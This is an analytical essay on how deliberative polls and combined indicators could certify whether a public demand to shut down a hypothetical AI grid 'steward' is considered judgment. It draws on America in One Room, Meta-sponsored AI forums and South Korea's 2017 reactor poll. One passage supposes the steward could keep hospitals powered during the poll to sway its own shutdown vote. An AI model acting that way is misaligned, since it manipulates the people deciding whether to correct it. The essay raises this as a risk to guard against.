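$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{g_P - d_P^2}{n_P} + \frac{g_C - d_C^2}{n_C}}$$

The margin of error on the change is about 7 points, so deliberation probably reduced support by between 4 and 18 points. The final 52% has its own margin of about 5 points, so the body could be fairly sure that deliberation reduced support and still not know whether a majority of an informed public would want the steward shut down.

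### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 Americans met in Dallas for America in One Room, a deliberative poll on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Some opinions changed substantially. Bzdek's *Can deliberation save democracy?* reports that Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%.

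Many of the Republicans had worried about crime and unpaid taxes, and Fishkin says they learned that undocumented immigrants pay a good deal of tax and have low crime rates. Democrats learned what the bonds would cost. The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most. These figures compare participants' views before and after deliberation, without subtracting the change in a control group.

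A larger 2021 poll on climate and energy took place on Stanford's online platform. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports that the 962 participants changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions. On 22 of the 27 most polarised questions, the change was also significant compared with a control group of 661. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more, while Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants.

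Participants also became more worried about the environment than the control group did, and those whose worry grew more tended to shift further towards supporting climate action. A body that treated rising fear as a sign of panic would have rated these participants' judgment as less considered, even though their fear rose after they heard both sides.

Researchers questioned both groups again in October 2022, just before the congressional elections. Among people who called climate the most important issue, participants were about 10% more likely than the control group to want the Democrats to control Congress. Among those who still thought climate unimportant, participants were 23% less likely to want this. So participants' voting preferences had become more closely tied to how much they cared about climate. There was no such difference for crime, which the poll hadn't covered. *Scaling Dialogue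 for Democracy* adds that the 2019 event also influenced voting a year later.

These are effects on voting, and someone can keep basing their vote on climate after forgetting why they came to support nuclear power. A certifying body can't infer from them how much of a 39-point shift on immigration would remain after a year. To find out, it would have to ask participants and controls the original policy questions again.

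### Polls on AI

In October 2025, Fishkin's Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on proposals in a Colorado law about AI that makes decisions affecting people's work, health care and housing. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

Samples of this size can miss a lot. If 30% of each group switched sides between surveys, the margin of error on the effect of deliberation would be about 10 points nationally and 20 points in Colorado. An 11-point effect like the one in the steward example would be barely detectable in the national sample and well within chance in the Colorado sample. (Average scores on a scale can reveal somewhat smaller effects than a count of supporters.)

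Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one in 2026, according to KUNC's *Majority of Coloradans dislike AI, new survey finds* (2026). A finding about the steward would also go out of date if the steward's operators changed how it rations power while the body was still counting answers.

Goyal and colleagues measured opinion mixing in the first two polls of a series that Meta has sponsored with the lab. The second, in October 2023, was about chatbots and had 1,545 participants from four countries, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. In 2024 the subject was AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports around 900 participants in five countries and 1,000 controls. A forum in November 2025 covered AI wearables, such as glasses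 that can record what their wearer sees.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compares answers from all three forums on whether AI has a positive impact on participants' lives. The figures combine questions about everyday life, work and personal life.

| Year | Country | Positive before | Positive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 78% | 82% |
| 2023 | Spain | 66% | 75% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56% | 61% |
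| 2023 | United States | 50% | 54% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77% | 89% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76% | 88% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 76% | 84% |
| 2024 | India | 71% | 83% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 63% | 64% |
| 2025 | United States | 38% | 47% |

People became more positive in every case. But Americans who deliberated in 2025 ended up less positive than the 2023 participants had been before deliberating. The forums had different participants and topics, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, American opinion apparently changed more over those two years than it did during a deliberative poll, and a body that held its poll at a different time could have got a different "considered" answer.

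The 2025 forum also asked 319 Americans how AI glasses should behave and who should control them. People who answered in the middle of the scale make up the rest of each total.

| Proposal | Support, before → after | Oppose, before → after | Don't know, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses decide for themselves when to record | 18% → 16% | 55% → 73% | 13% → 4% |
| Glasses choose what to record but ask first | 41% → 46% | 29% → 33% | 15% → 4% |
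| Glasses record only when the wearer says so | 73% → 86% | 9% → 3% | 10% → 2% |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 63% → 80% | 21% → 9% | 7% → 2% |
| The AI assistant decides how people use the glasses in public | 22% → 20% | 60% → 66% | 11% → 5% |

Support for letting the glasses decide when to record hardly changed, but opposition rose by 18 points as people who had been undecided or in the middle moved to opposing it. Reporting only the level of support would have hidden this shift. On the second proposal, support and opposition both grew, and the share in favour among people who took a side was 58% both before and after the forum. These are changes among participants only.

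In a separate industry-wide forum that November, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. Stanford FSI reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were open to riskier uses with safeguards such as privacy protection and user control.

An experiment in Norway studied a topic closer to the steward. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues (*AI & Society*, 2024) had people deliberate about using AI in public services to help decide where refugees settle, what support jobseekers get and which prisoners receive parole. After learning about these uses, participants were more supportive of them overall. The comparison group had also deliberated, but about a different topic, so, as Gelauff and colleagues point out, the groups didn't differ because only one had volunteered to deliberate.

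The Norwegian result isn't a reliable forecast for the steward, because the Norwegian participants were learning about systems that might help officials, while the public in the example would be learning about a system that had just cut off a hospital.

### Reading a large shift, or none

If support for a shutdown fell from 70% to 35% among participants but stayed at 70% in the control group, much of the original support would have depended on gaps in what people had heard or thought about. This is the clearest evidence a deliberative poll can give that an opinion wasn't a considered judgment. It applies to the total, not to every supporter. In the earlier example, 70 of every 100 participants wanted a shutdown at first, and 44 of those 70 still wanted one after deliberating.

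A poll in which nothing changes is harder to interpret. Voting intentions stayed about the same in only one of the pre-vote polls that Fishkin and Luskin discuss, the Danish poll on the euro. They suggest this was because Danes already knew a lot about the European Union after six earlier referendums. But opinions could also stay the same because the briefing was dull or the discussion too short.

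In the glasses forum, few people wanted the AI assistant to decide how others use the glasses in public, and deliberation barely changed how many did. The same participants changed their views a great deal on other questions in the same sessions, so their steady answer about the assistant was probably a settled one. A body polling on the steward could include some questions on which it expects opinions to shift, along with a test of what people have learned. If knowledge rises and other answers shift while support for a shutdown stays at 70%, that support looks much more like a considered judgment.

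Gelauff and colleagues list five hours of scheduled small-group time for the climate poll and the glasses forum, but two and a half for the poll on AI policies. They also report that from February 2025 to February 2026, a software fault stopped the platform from showing participants the prompts that encourage quiet people to speak, although it recorded them as shown. This period covers all the 2025 polls on AI described above. Replacing human moderators with software doesn't seem to reduce opinion shifts by itself. A Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to different formats found similar shifts in person, on a video call with a human moderator, and on the Stanford platform without one.

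A large and lasting shift doesn't show that the new opinion is better, since a false briefing would also change minds. Fishkin and Luskin offer some evidence that people move for good reasons. The participants who know the most at the end account for a disproportionate share of the net change, and participants' policy preferences fit their values and factual beliefs more closely afterwards. But both patterns could also appear if participants had learned a false briefing well.

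Deliberation can also make it easier to work out what a majority wants. The options for the steward can be placed on a line from carrying on, through suspension and replacement, to permanent shutdown. A person's preferences are single-peaked if they like options less and less as they move away from their favourite in either direction. When everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line, majority votes between pairs of options can't produce a cycle in which each option loses to another. Fishkin and Luskin report that deliberation brings more people's preferences into this pattern, at least on issues that aren't already prominent. That condition is a problem here, because the steward would be highly prominent a month after thirty deaths.

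### Who writes the briefing

Whoever prepares the materials can influence the result of a deliberative poll. The ten rises in optimism about AI all came from forums that Meta sponsored. Learning about AI may make people like it more, as in Norway. The materials may also have given more vivid examples of benefits than of harms, and the before-and-after figures can't distinguish these explanations. The Living Library notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy.

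Fishkin's safeguards are the advisory board, the opposing experts and a published briefing that outsiders can criticize. An advisory committee also vetted the materials for the glasses forum. Such checks work better on the briefing's arguments than on the choice of questions. The three proposals about recording were that the glasses should decide for themselves, ask first or wait for an instruction. Participants could not choose glasses that don't record at all. If the steward's operator set the agenda, it could hold a carefully balanced discussion of how the steward should ration power without the demand to switch the steward off ever coming up.

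More than half of the American participants in the glasses forum also used a chatbot that answered questions only from the briefing. Such a chatbot has the same gaps as the briefing. (Researchers have started to compare chatbot conversations with deliberative polls as ways of forming opinions.) For the steward, people with opposite views of the shutdown should each write part of the briefing, and each side should be able to add proposals.

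### Whether groups become more extreme

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans, because members hear more arguments for the popular side and want to fit in. He calls this the law of group polarization, and experiments with mock juries support it.

Fishkin and Luskin checked for group polarization in deliberative polls and found that only about half of the small groups became more extreme. Opinions within groups sometimes converged and sometimes spread out. Fishkin and Luskin say deliberative polls might differ from juries because moderators bring up arguments for both sides, the group doesn't have to reach a verdict, and members record their final opinions in private. Sunstein has accepted that the results don't fit his law of group polarization.

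Drift towards a group's starting majority is harder to rule out when public opinion is already lopsided. If 70% want a shutdown and the organisers randomly assign people to groups of ten, about 85% of the groups will start with a majority for shutdown and only 5% with a majority against. If groups then drifted towards their starting majority, support in the whole sample would rise, and the control group wouldn't reveal the cause because its members never met. The body would have to check whether groups that began at nine to one moved further than those that began evenly split.

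Having no verdict may also offer less protection if participants know that their answers will bind the steward. Most of the polls described here were advisory, but in 2017 South Korea's government agreed to follow the result of one on whether to halt construction of two nuclear reactors.

### Who turns up

Organisers invite a random sample, but some people decline. Fishkin and Luskin found that participants tend to be slightly older, better educated and more interested in the topic than those who decline, though they consider the differences small. Paying people, covering their travel and televising the event all help persuade people to come.

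Online polls are easier to join and leave than in-person ones. Gelauff and colleagues report that 1,262 people were assigned to a discussion room for the climate poll, but the results include answers from only 962. They explain that published reports generally include only people who completed the surveys both before and after the discussion. If people who found the discussion one-sided were more likely to log off, the results would overstate how much it persuaded people. The body should therefore publish the starting opinions of everyone who dropped out and try to interview them again.

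A control group doesn't fully solve this, because its members didn't agree to spend a weekend talking about electricity, and people who do agree may be readier to change their minds. The Norwegian design deals with that difference by having the comparison group deliberate about something else. It still can't show how people who would refuse any invitation would have responded.

### Whether people become more consistent, or notice that they changed

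*A different take on the deliberative poll* (Sturgis, 2005) found little overall gain in the consistency of people's views on related questions after deliberation in five British polls held in the 1990s. A gain might be expected if deliberation makes opinions more considered. The paper tested for one by comparing how strongly answers to different questions were associated before and after deliberation.

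This appears to conflict with Fishkin and Luskin's finding that policy preferences fit people's values better after deliberation, and with the rising scores on the Deliberative Reason Index, but the measures differ. Sturgis measured whether attitudes correlate across people, which can happen because people adopt their party's positions. A man might oppose the steward, data centres and automated parole because his party does, and so hold highly consistent views. If he deliberates and decides that he objects only to the steward, his views become less predictable and arguably better considered. So the British result weakens the case that deliberation generally makes people's opinions more consistent, but doesn't show that deliberation fails to improve them.

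People are also poor judges of whether their own opinions have changed. Participants in two Finnish mini-publics, on nuclear power in 2006 and immigration in 2012, gave their opinions before and after the event and were then asked whether their position had changed. Only 22% in the nuclear event and 21% in the immigration event agreed that it had. Their answers were barely related to how far their recorded opinions had moved for or against the policy (the correlations were 0.07 and 0.19). People were a little better at noticing when they had switched sides. Those who had become more extreme were, if anything, less likely to say that they had changed (−0.32 and −0.20).

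Part of the mismatch must come from unsteady survey answers, since people can't remember changing their minds when only their answers changed. Someone can also weigh an argument properly and forget by Sunday evening that they ever thought otherwise. But the results cast some doubt on the idea that people in deliberation knowingly give way to the better argument. They also give the certifying body another reason to have a panel in place before any accident, because it can't rely on people to report afterwards whether they have changed their minds about the steward.

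## South Korea's 2017 poll on halting two nuclear reactors

The closest precedent for an override rule is from 2017, when the South Korean government let a deliberative poll decide whether to stop building two nuclear reactors. The reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, were being built near Ulsan, and almost 4 million people lived within 30 km of them. A strong earthquake had struck less than 50 km away in 2016, and Moon Jae-in had promised in his presidential campaign to scrap the project.

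When Moon took office in May, the reactors were 28.8% complete. The state-run operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), had already spent about $1.4 billion, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). In June Moon announced that citizens would decide whether to halt the project, and in July KHNP suspended construction. Neither side had asked for this process. In their evaluation, *공론화위원회 발전방안 연구*, Joo, Lee and Park (주, 이 and 박, 2019) of Hanyang University in Seoul write that anti-nuclear groups accused Moon of retreating from his promise. Villagers next to the site wanted the reactors for the jobs and payments they would bring.

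The poll's result was formally only a recommendation, but Moon said his government would follow it "no matter what", as Jung reported in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*.

### Choosing and briefing the participants

A committee of nine ran the poll. The government let both sides strike names from a list of 29 candidates and chose eight members from the 17 who remained, along with a chair. This kept out people with a stake in the answer, but also people who knew the subject. A separate verification committee that audited the whole process complained that candidates were excluded for having done research in the field. Anyone setting up a body to judge demands about the steward would face the same problem, since the people who understand the steward best will often have worked on it.

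Pollsters interviewed 20,006 people by telephone in August and September. The committee drew 500 people from the 5,047 who were willing to continue, matching them to the larger sample by sex, age and opinion about the reactors. Of these, 471 completed the 33-day process.

Each side wrote a chapter of a 70-page briefing book. Half the copies had the two chapters in reverse order, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation. Experts checked the figures but not the arguments. The two sides quarrelled over the contents for so long that the book reached participants 12 days late, which left them about two weeks to read it instead of the usual four. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which argued for construction, said that its opponents had accepted only two of its 19 objections to their chapter and had left 12 false statements in it.

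Participants could also watch 11 online lectures, one from the committee and five from each side. In mid-October they met for a three-day forum in Cheonan. Three sessions covered the general case, safety and the environment, and the economics, and a fourth was a final review. In each session, experts from both sides gave presentations, groups of nine or ten people discussed them for an hour, and each group asked each side one question.

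### What changed between the surveys

The committee surveyed participants by telephone, at an orientation day, on arrival in Cheonan and at the end of the forum. The orientation survey didn't ask for a verdict on the reactors. The committee's own report gives these results for the others (the last column follows from the rest):

| Survey | Resume | Halt | Undecided | Resume, among those who took a side |
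|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| Arrival at the forum | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59.3% |
| End of the forum | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59.2% |
| End of the forum, with no undecided option | 59.5% | 40.5% | – | 59.5% |

Support for resuming construction rose by 23 points, and support for halting it rose by 13. Among people who took a side, the split barely changed in seven weeks. The committee's chair nevertheless told reporters that participants had become increasingly convinced that construction should resume.

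The counts for the three-day forum, from *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021), show why. They differ slightly from the official percentages, probably because the committee weighted its results.

| View on arrival | Halt at the end | Resume at the end | Undecided or don't know at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt (153 people) | 147 | 3 | 3 |
| Resume (209 people) | 8 | 198 | 3 |
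| Undecided (109 people) | 36 | 64 | 9 |

Of the 362 people who arrived with a view, only 11 changed sides, and most of those moved towards halting. The lead for resuming grew from 56 people to 74 because initially undecided people chose resuming over halting by 64 to 36. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, counted more undecided people, about 130 before the forum and 13 after it. They work at a graduate school that belongs to KHNP's parent company.

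The forum mostly helped undecided people form an opinion, so the 23-point rise is not good evidence that the public changed its mind. By contrast, there were large reversals in America in One Room.

On a separate question about the long run, 53.2% of participants wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power, 35.5% wanted to keep it at the same level and 9.7% wanted more. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, suggests that people wanted less nuclear power but thought the country couldn't yet switch to renewable energy. That position is coherent, but it isn't clear how many people held it. The Diplomat describes a single majority that wanted both to resume construction and to reduce nuclear power. However, 59.5% wanted the first and 53.2% the second, which guarantees only that at least about 13% wanted both. Moon accepted both results,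 letting construction resume and keeping his plan to phase out nuclear power gradually.

### How the poll does on each indicator

The override demand in this case was to halt construction, and it lost. The people who deliberated also gave the verdict, so nobody had to decide whether a majority's demand was well considered enough to obey. A certifying body could still assess how good their judgment was.

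The committee measured informedness better than any other indicator. It asked participants eight questions on nuclear power and energy. Scores rose from survey to survey, and by the end 68.5% of participants got at least six right. Joo and colleagues suggest that this share should have been closer to 80% or 90%. The harder problem was that the experts disagreed about basic facts, so no quiz could fairly test participants on them. The experts disputed, for example, cancer rates near nuclear plants and whether the country would have enough electricity without more reactors. During one session, participants demanded that someone establish which experts were right before the discussion went on.

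Over the weekend, 95% of those who arrived with a view kept it. But the surveys ended on the day of the vote, so they can't show whether the 100 people who had just made up their minds still held the same view a few months later.

The committee hardly tested the effect of wording. Removing the undecided option barely changed the balance between the two sides, which is mildly reassuring. The committee could also have run a split ballot, telling only half of the telephone sample how much KHNP had already spent, but its published results include no such experiment.

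Some evidence suggests that people's choices rested on reasons. Participants rated the importance of six considerations before and after the forum. Kim and colleagues found that those who cared more about a stable and cheap electricity supply were more likely to choose resuming construction, while those who cared more about safety and the environment were less likely to. Almost none of the ratings changed during the forum, even though about a hundred people made up their minds. They may have worked out which option served their existing priorities, or they may have picked the side that seemed to be winning. The ratings are consistent with both explanations, and the committee's results include neither a Deliberative Reason Index nor grades for the discussions.

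The poll had no control group to compare the opinion shift against, which the analysis of the forum counts lists among its limitations. Before the poll, Fishkin had recommended interviewing a control group from the original 20,000 on the same weekend as the forum, in the Korea JoongAng Daily article *Why deliberative polling?*. The whole country was arguing about the reactors at the time, with televised debates and public meetings, so some of the undecided would probably have made up their minds without taking part.

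Given this record, a strict body would have had to refuse to certify either result. A more lenient one could point out that participants learned a good deal and that the balance between the two sides held steady as they learned.

### What the critics said

An hour split among ten people gave each only six minutes to speak, and groups used part of that hour to agree on their questions to the experts. The verification committee found that a few people dominated some discussions while quieter ones hardly spoke. Even so, 90.4% of participants rated the process as fair.

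Some commentators thought suspending construction beforehand pressured participants to vote against the reactors. A conflict mediator whom Joo and colleagues interviewed saw a bias in the opposite direction, because the money already spent made the economic case for finishing the reactors more persuasive. Both could be right, and no survey measured either effect.

The verification committee was most critical of the imbalance between the experts. The side in favour of construction sent ten, nearly all nuclear specialists, including three from KHNP. Only six of the other side's twelve were academics, and the rest included campaigners and a local resident. The committee called the failure to correct this a serious error, since the result favoured the side with more expertise. But that side was already ahead in the telephone survey, before participants had heard any of the experts, so the imbalance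 can't explain its original lead, though it may have made that lead harder to overturn.

People who lived near the site had little say. Supporters of construction wanted to add about 150 residents from within 5 km, but the committee refused because this would have given one area too much weight. A proportional sample of 471 would include about 37 of the 4 million people who live within 30 km, and probably none from the neighbouring villages. A national poll on the steward would also include hardly anyone from the district where the steward cut the power.

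In *Compensation to Local Residents*, Kim and Yim (2018) argue that recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what one heard last, affected the final survey. The survey asked participants to write down what the government should do whichever way the decision went. Their answers mentioned local residents, businesses and land 189 times, although the briefings had barely mentioned compensating residents. But just before the survey, a speaker against the reactors had described villagers near another plant who had spent years camped in protest, asking the government to move them. Kim and Yim presented this work at a meeting of the Korean Nuclear Society, which had campaigned for the reactors.

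This is thin evidence. Kim and Yim analysed answers from the last survey only, so they can't show that the speech increased these mentions. Of the 189, 119 were about what to do if construction stopped, which would cost the villages jobs and payments. People could think of compensation for that without hearing a speech. The answers were also about follow-up measures, not the vote. Still, the organisers could have avoided the problem by following Fishkin's advice to have experts answer questions instead of giving speeches.

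Most of the technical analysis of this poll comes from people with ties to the nuclear industry, and much of the criticism of its fairness comes from the two campaigns. The verification committee and the Hanyang researchers belonged to neither side, so their complaints about time and expertise are more credible.

A similar poll in Japan moved opinion against nuclear power, which suggests that deliberation does not simply make people favor a technology once experts have explained it. In 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster, the Japanese government held a deliberative poll on how much nuclear power the country should use by 2030. Support for using none rose from 32.6% to 41.1% after participants received the briefing and to 46.7% after the forum, according to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*.

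### What later opinion can show

The next government's energy plan, in January 2023, ended the gradual phase-out by dropping the scheduled closures of ageing reactors and adding two new reactors, according to the anti-nuclear campaigner Lee Heon-seok (이, 2024) in *기후위기 대응과 정부의 핵진흥 정책에 대한 제안*.

In January 2026 the government commissioned two ordinary opinion surveys about building a further pair. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey* gives the results:

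| | Gallup Korea (interviewers, 1,519 people) | Realmeter (automated calls, 1,505 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead with the new reactors | 69.6% | 61.9% |
| Halt the plans | 22.5% | 30.8% |
| Nuclear power is necessary | 89.5% | 82.0% |
| Nuclear power is safe | 60.1% | 60.5% |

Public opinion in 2026 doesn't show whether participants in the 2017 poll judged carefully. Most South Koreans now want to build more reactors. A defender of the poll could cite this as support for its verdict on the two reactors, and a critic could cite it against the participants' preference for less nuclear power. But the 2017 question was about finishing two reactors that KHNP had already begun, while the 2026 question was about starting new ones. The people who answered in 2026 also hadn't deliberated, and they had seen eight more years of electricity bills, climate policy and reactors in operation. A participant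 who judged carefully in 2017 could have changed their mind since then for good reasons, and a careless one could have happened to choose a view that later became popular.

Support for the new reactors also differed between the two surveys by almost eight points, more than sampling error would explain. People may answer an interviewer differently from a recording, or the two methods may reach different people. When two polls released on the same day differ this much, a later poll is unlikely to be a reliable way to judge an earlier one.

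### Why the steward would be a harder case

South Korea could pause construction of the reactors with little harm while participants deliberated. *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*, an article from the industry news service World Nuclear News, reports that KHNP expected the three-month suspension to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million), roughly 6% of what it had already spent. The unfinished reactors supplied no electricity, so no hospital depended on them. By contrast, suspending the steward for three months in winter could cause deaths, but leaving it on would mean that people had to deliberate under a system many of them thought dangerous.

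Shin-Kori 5 and 6 also could not affect the poll. KHNP's staff argued for them, but the other side could see who was speaking and respond. The steward, by contrast, would be running the grid for all 33 days. It could keep every hospital supplied until the vote, whatever that took, and participants could not know whether it would continue afterwards.

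## How often a test for considered judgment would be wrong

The South Korean organisers published percentages and left others to debate their quality. A certifying body has to answer yes or no, and any yes-or-no test will sometimes give false positives and false negatives. Doctors have the same problem with diagnostic tests, and the arithmetic they use also applies to override demands.

Suppose that 1,000 strong override demands come before certifying bodies over many years, and that 300 of them are considered judgments. The test passes 80% of the considered demands and 15% of the rest. (All these numbers are invented.)

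| | Certified | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Not considered | 105 | 595 | 700 |
| Total | 345 | 655 | 1,000 |

The test gets only 165 demands in 1,000 wrong, but about 30% of its certificates are false acceptances. A certified demand is considered 240 times out of 345, or about 70% of the time. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the general formula for a positive medical test. In the terms of an override rule, it is

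$$\Pr(\text{considered} \mid \text{certified}) = \frac{f s}{f s + (1-f)\,q}$$

where f is the share of all demands that are considered, s is the share of considered demands that pass, and q is the share of the others that pass.

How often the test would be wrong depends heavily on f, the share of all demands that are considered. With the same test, 37% of certified demands would be considered if one demand in ten were considered overall, and 89% if six in ten were. Nobody knows f, and it surely varies. A demand that appears within a week of a blackout is less likely to be considered than one that has grown through three years of public argument, so if both are certified, we should be less confident that the demand made after the blackout is considered.

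### Requiring all, most or any of the indicators

The body could use several indicators to reduce its errors. Suppose it has four, each of which passes 80% of considered demands and 15% of the rest, and that their mistakes have nothing to do with one another. The chance that a considered demand passes all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. Looser rules give these results for the same 1,000 demands:

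| Rule | Considered demands certified (of 300) | Other demands certified (of 700) | Certified demands that are considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all four | 123 | Fewer than 1 | 99.7% |
| Pass at least three | 246 | 8 | 97% |
| Pass at least two | 292 | 77 | 79% |
| Pass any one | Nearly 300 | 335 | 47% |

Requiring a demand to pass all four indicators almost eliminates false acceptances, but it rejects 177 publics that had thought the matter through. Letting a demand fail one indicator would accept 123 of them and add about eight false acceptances.

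Health officials faced the same choice during the Covid pandemic. According to Böttcher and colleagues, a study in Vienna counted people as previously infected only if all three of their tests were positive, while one in Santiago needed only one positive result out of four tests.

Counting passes treats every indicator as equally informative. A weighted sum gives more weight to the better ones. Suppose a deliberative poll passes 90% of considered demands and 10% of the rest, while a quiz passes 80% and 40%. Passing the poll multiplies the odds that a demand is considered by 90/10, or 9, and failing it divides them by 9. Passing the quiz only doubles the odds, and failing it divides them by 3. (Adding the logarithms of these factors gives the weighted sum.) If the odds start at 3 to 7, they become:

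| Poll | Quiz | Chance that the demand is considered |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 89% |
| Pass | Fail | 56% |
| Fail | Pass | 9% |
| Fail | Fail | 2% |

A rule requiring both would treat the second and third rows alike, although the demand in the second row is more likely than not to reflect considered judgment. But the weights are only as accurate as the error rates used to set them, and in a weighted sum a high score on one indicator can offset a very low score on another. A public with stable, coherent opinions could still get a good total without knowing that a shutdown would cut off the heating. The body could prevent this by setting a minimum for each indicator as well as for the sum.

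The order of the tests doesn't affect the accuracy of any of these rules, but it does affect how much testing is needed. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, point out that when a patient must test positive on every test, doctors can stop at the first negative result. If a body required all four indicators and started with a quick split ballot, it would need a second test for only 345 of the 1,000 demands at the pass rates above.

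### When indicators make the same mistakes

The 99.7% figure depends on the four indicators failing independently, which they probably wouldn't. A convincing false report that reached the whole country could lead the public to pass all four by mistake, because people may remember its details for the quiz, repeat its arguments to an interviewer, give the same answer a month later and rank their options consistently with it.

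Suppose that in half of all cases a common cause like this makes the four indicators agree, so that they work as a single test, and that in the other half they remain independent. Requiring all four now certifies 181 considered demands, more than before, but it also certifies 53 that are not considered, up from fewer than one. The share of certified demands that are considered drops to 77%. If the indicators always agreed, the other three would add nothing to the first, and the share would return to 70%.

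Passing one indicator can also make passing another less likely. Böttcher and colleagues describe two Covid tests, one for the virus and one for antibodies. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then the virus may have gone, so an infected person may never test positive on both at once. Similarly, a public that has just changed its mind for a good reason would do well on reason-responsiveness and badly on stability over time. If considered demands tend to fail different indicators, fewer than 41% will pass all four. In the worst case, each indicator rejects a different 20% of considered demands, and only 20% pass all four.

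### No record of which demands were considered

Researchers measure how often a medical test is wrong by comparing its results with a gold standard, such as a biopsy, that shows who has the disease. We have no comparable set of past demands that an independent method has marked "considered" or "not considered", so we can't replace the 80% and 15% above with measured figures.

Using deliberative polls as the gold standard would assume, without testing, that one of the indicators is right. Judging by outcomes wouldn't work either, since careful judgments can still be wrong.

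When medical researchers have no gold standard, they sometimes give the same people several tests and fit a latent class model, which assumes two hidden groups and estimates the error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement among the tests. With two indicators, past demands would supply only three independent proportions (those that passed both, only the first, and only the second), but the model has five unknowns (the share of demands that are considered and two error rates for each indicator). Three indicators would be just enough, because they supply seven proportions for seven unknowns.

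This also assumes that the indicators fail independently. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that medical tests often work in similar ways, and that ignoring this biases the estimated error rates. Four indicators supply 15 proportions, but there are 21 unknowns to estimate from them if errors can be correlated within each of the six pairs, and to a different degree for considered and other demands. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, note that researchers can't always tell whether such correlations exist.

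Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested one way of handling these links on simulated data modelled on four real medical datasets. No such dataset exists for an override rule, because no country has ever made such a demand. Even with hundreds of cases, the model would only sort demands into two groups, which might be considered and unconsidered demands but might equally be demands from well-organised and badly organised movements.

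### Missing pass marks

The body would also have to set a passing score. In 2007 the political theorist John Dryzek reviewed research that used the Discourse Quality Index, which grades how people argue. He wrote that it was hard to say whether any of the deliberation was "actually good enough by any theoretical standards". The index could only rank discussions against each other.

Bächtiger and Lindell, in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*, tried to supply a standard by finding an unusually good discussion and comparing others with it. They chose a Swiss parliamentary debate from the 1990s about a constitutional article on languages, and singled out four committee sessions that independent coders thought came close to the ideal. These are the shares of speeches that met each standard:

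| | Sophisticated or in-depth justification | Appeal to the common good | Explicit respect | No respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four best Swiss sessions | 68% | 31% | 39% | 7% |
| The whole Swiss debate | 53% | 22% | 26% | 10% |
| Debates in four countries' parliaments | 39% | 15% | 12% | 24% |
| EuroPolis, the 2009 deliberative poll | 10% | 16% | 16% | 4% |

(The EuroPolis figure for justification is lower than the 37% in the earlier analysis because that graded each participant on their best speech.)

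If the pass mark were set at the level of the best Swiss sessions, both ordinary parliaments and a well-run deliberative poll would fail. Conditions also favored the Swiss politicians, who met behind closed doors on a subject that didn't divide them much and wanted a solution that every language group could accept. Few of these conditions would hold for a country arguing about thirty deaths.

Bächtiger and Lindell ask whether citizens and politicians should have to meet the same standards, and say benchmarking is still at an early stage. Their benchmark also depends on the coders' opinion of which sessions were good, so it can't provide the independent record the body lacks.

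Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, pointed out that the index has no standard procedure for combining its categories into one score, and that acceptable standards of discussion vary between societies. They had several AI models score 100 committee meetings of the Israeli parliament and averaged the category scores. With averaging, a perfectly polite debate with no reasons could get the same score on their four-point scale as a rude debate with excellent reasons.

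Shizgal and colleagues found that the models agreed more when using scoring guides an AI had written from the parliament's transcripts than when using guides based on theory. They add that agreement between raters doesn't make a score valid. Every rater could reward the same irrelevant quality, such as long sentences.

### Coaching and sabotage

Raising the pass mark stops more unconsidered demands from passing, but it also makes more considered ones fail. Suppose the body combines its indicators into a score out of 100, and that scores are normally distributed with a mean of 58 for considered demands, a mean of 40 for others, and a standard deviation of 10 for each group. A pass mark of 50 would then let through 79% of considered demands and 16% of the others. A pass mark of 55 would let through 62% and 7%, and one of 45 would let through 90% and 31%.

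These rates apply only while nobody is trying to influence the score. Once the body publishes its pass mark, campaigners can aim for it. If they learn to add 10 points to the score of a demand that nobody has thought about, half of such demands will pass instead of 16%. If 30% of all demands are considered, only about 40% of the certified ones would then be considered. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control.

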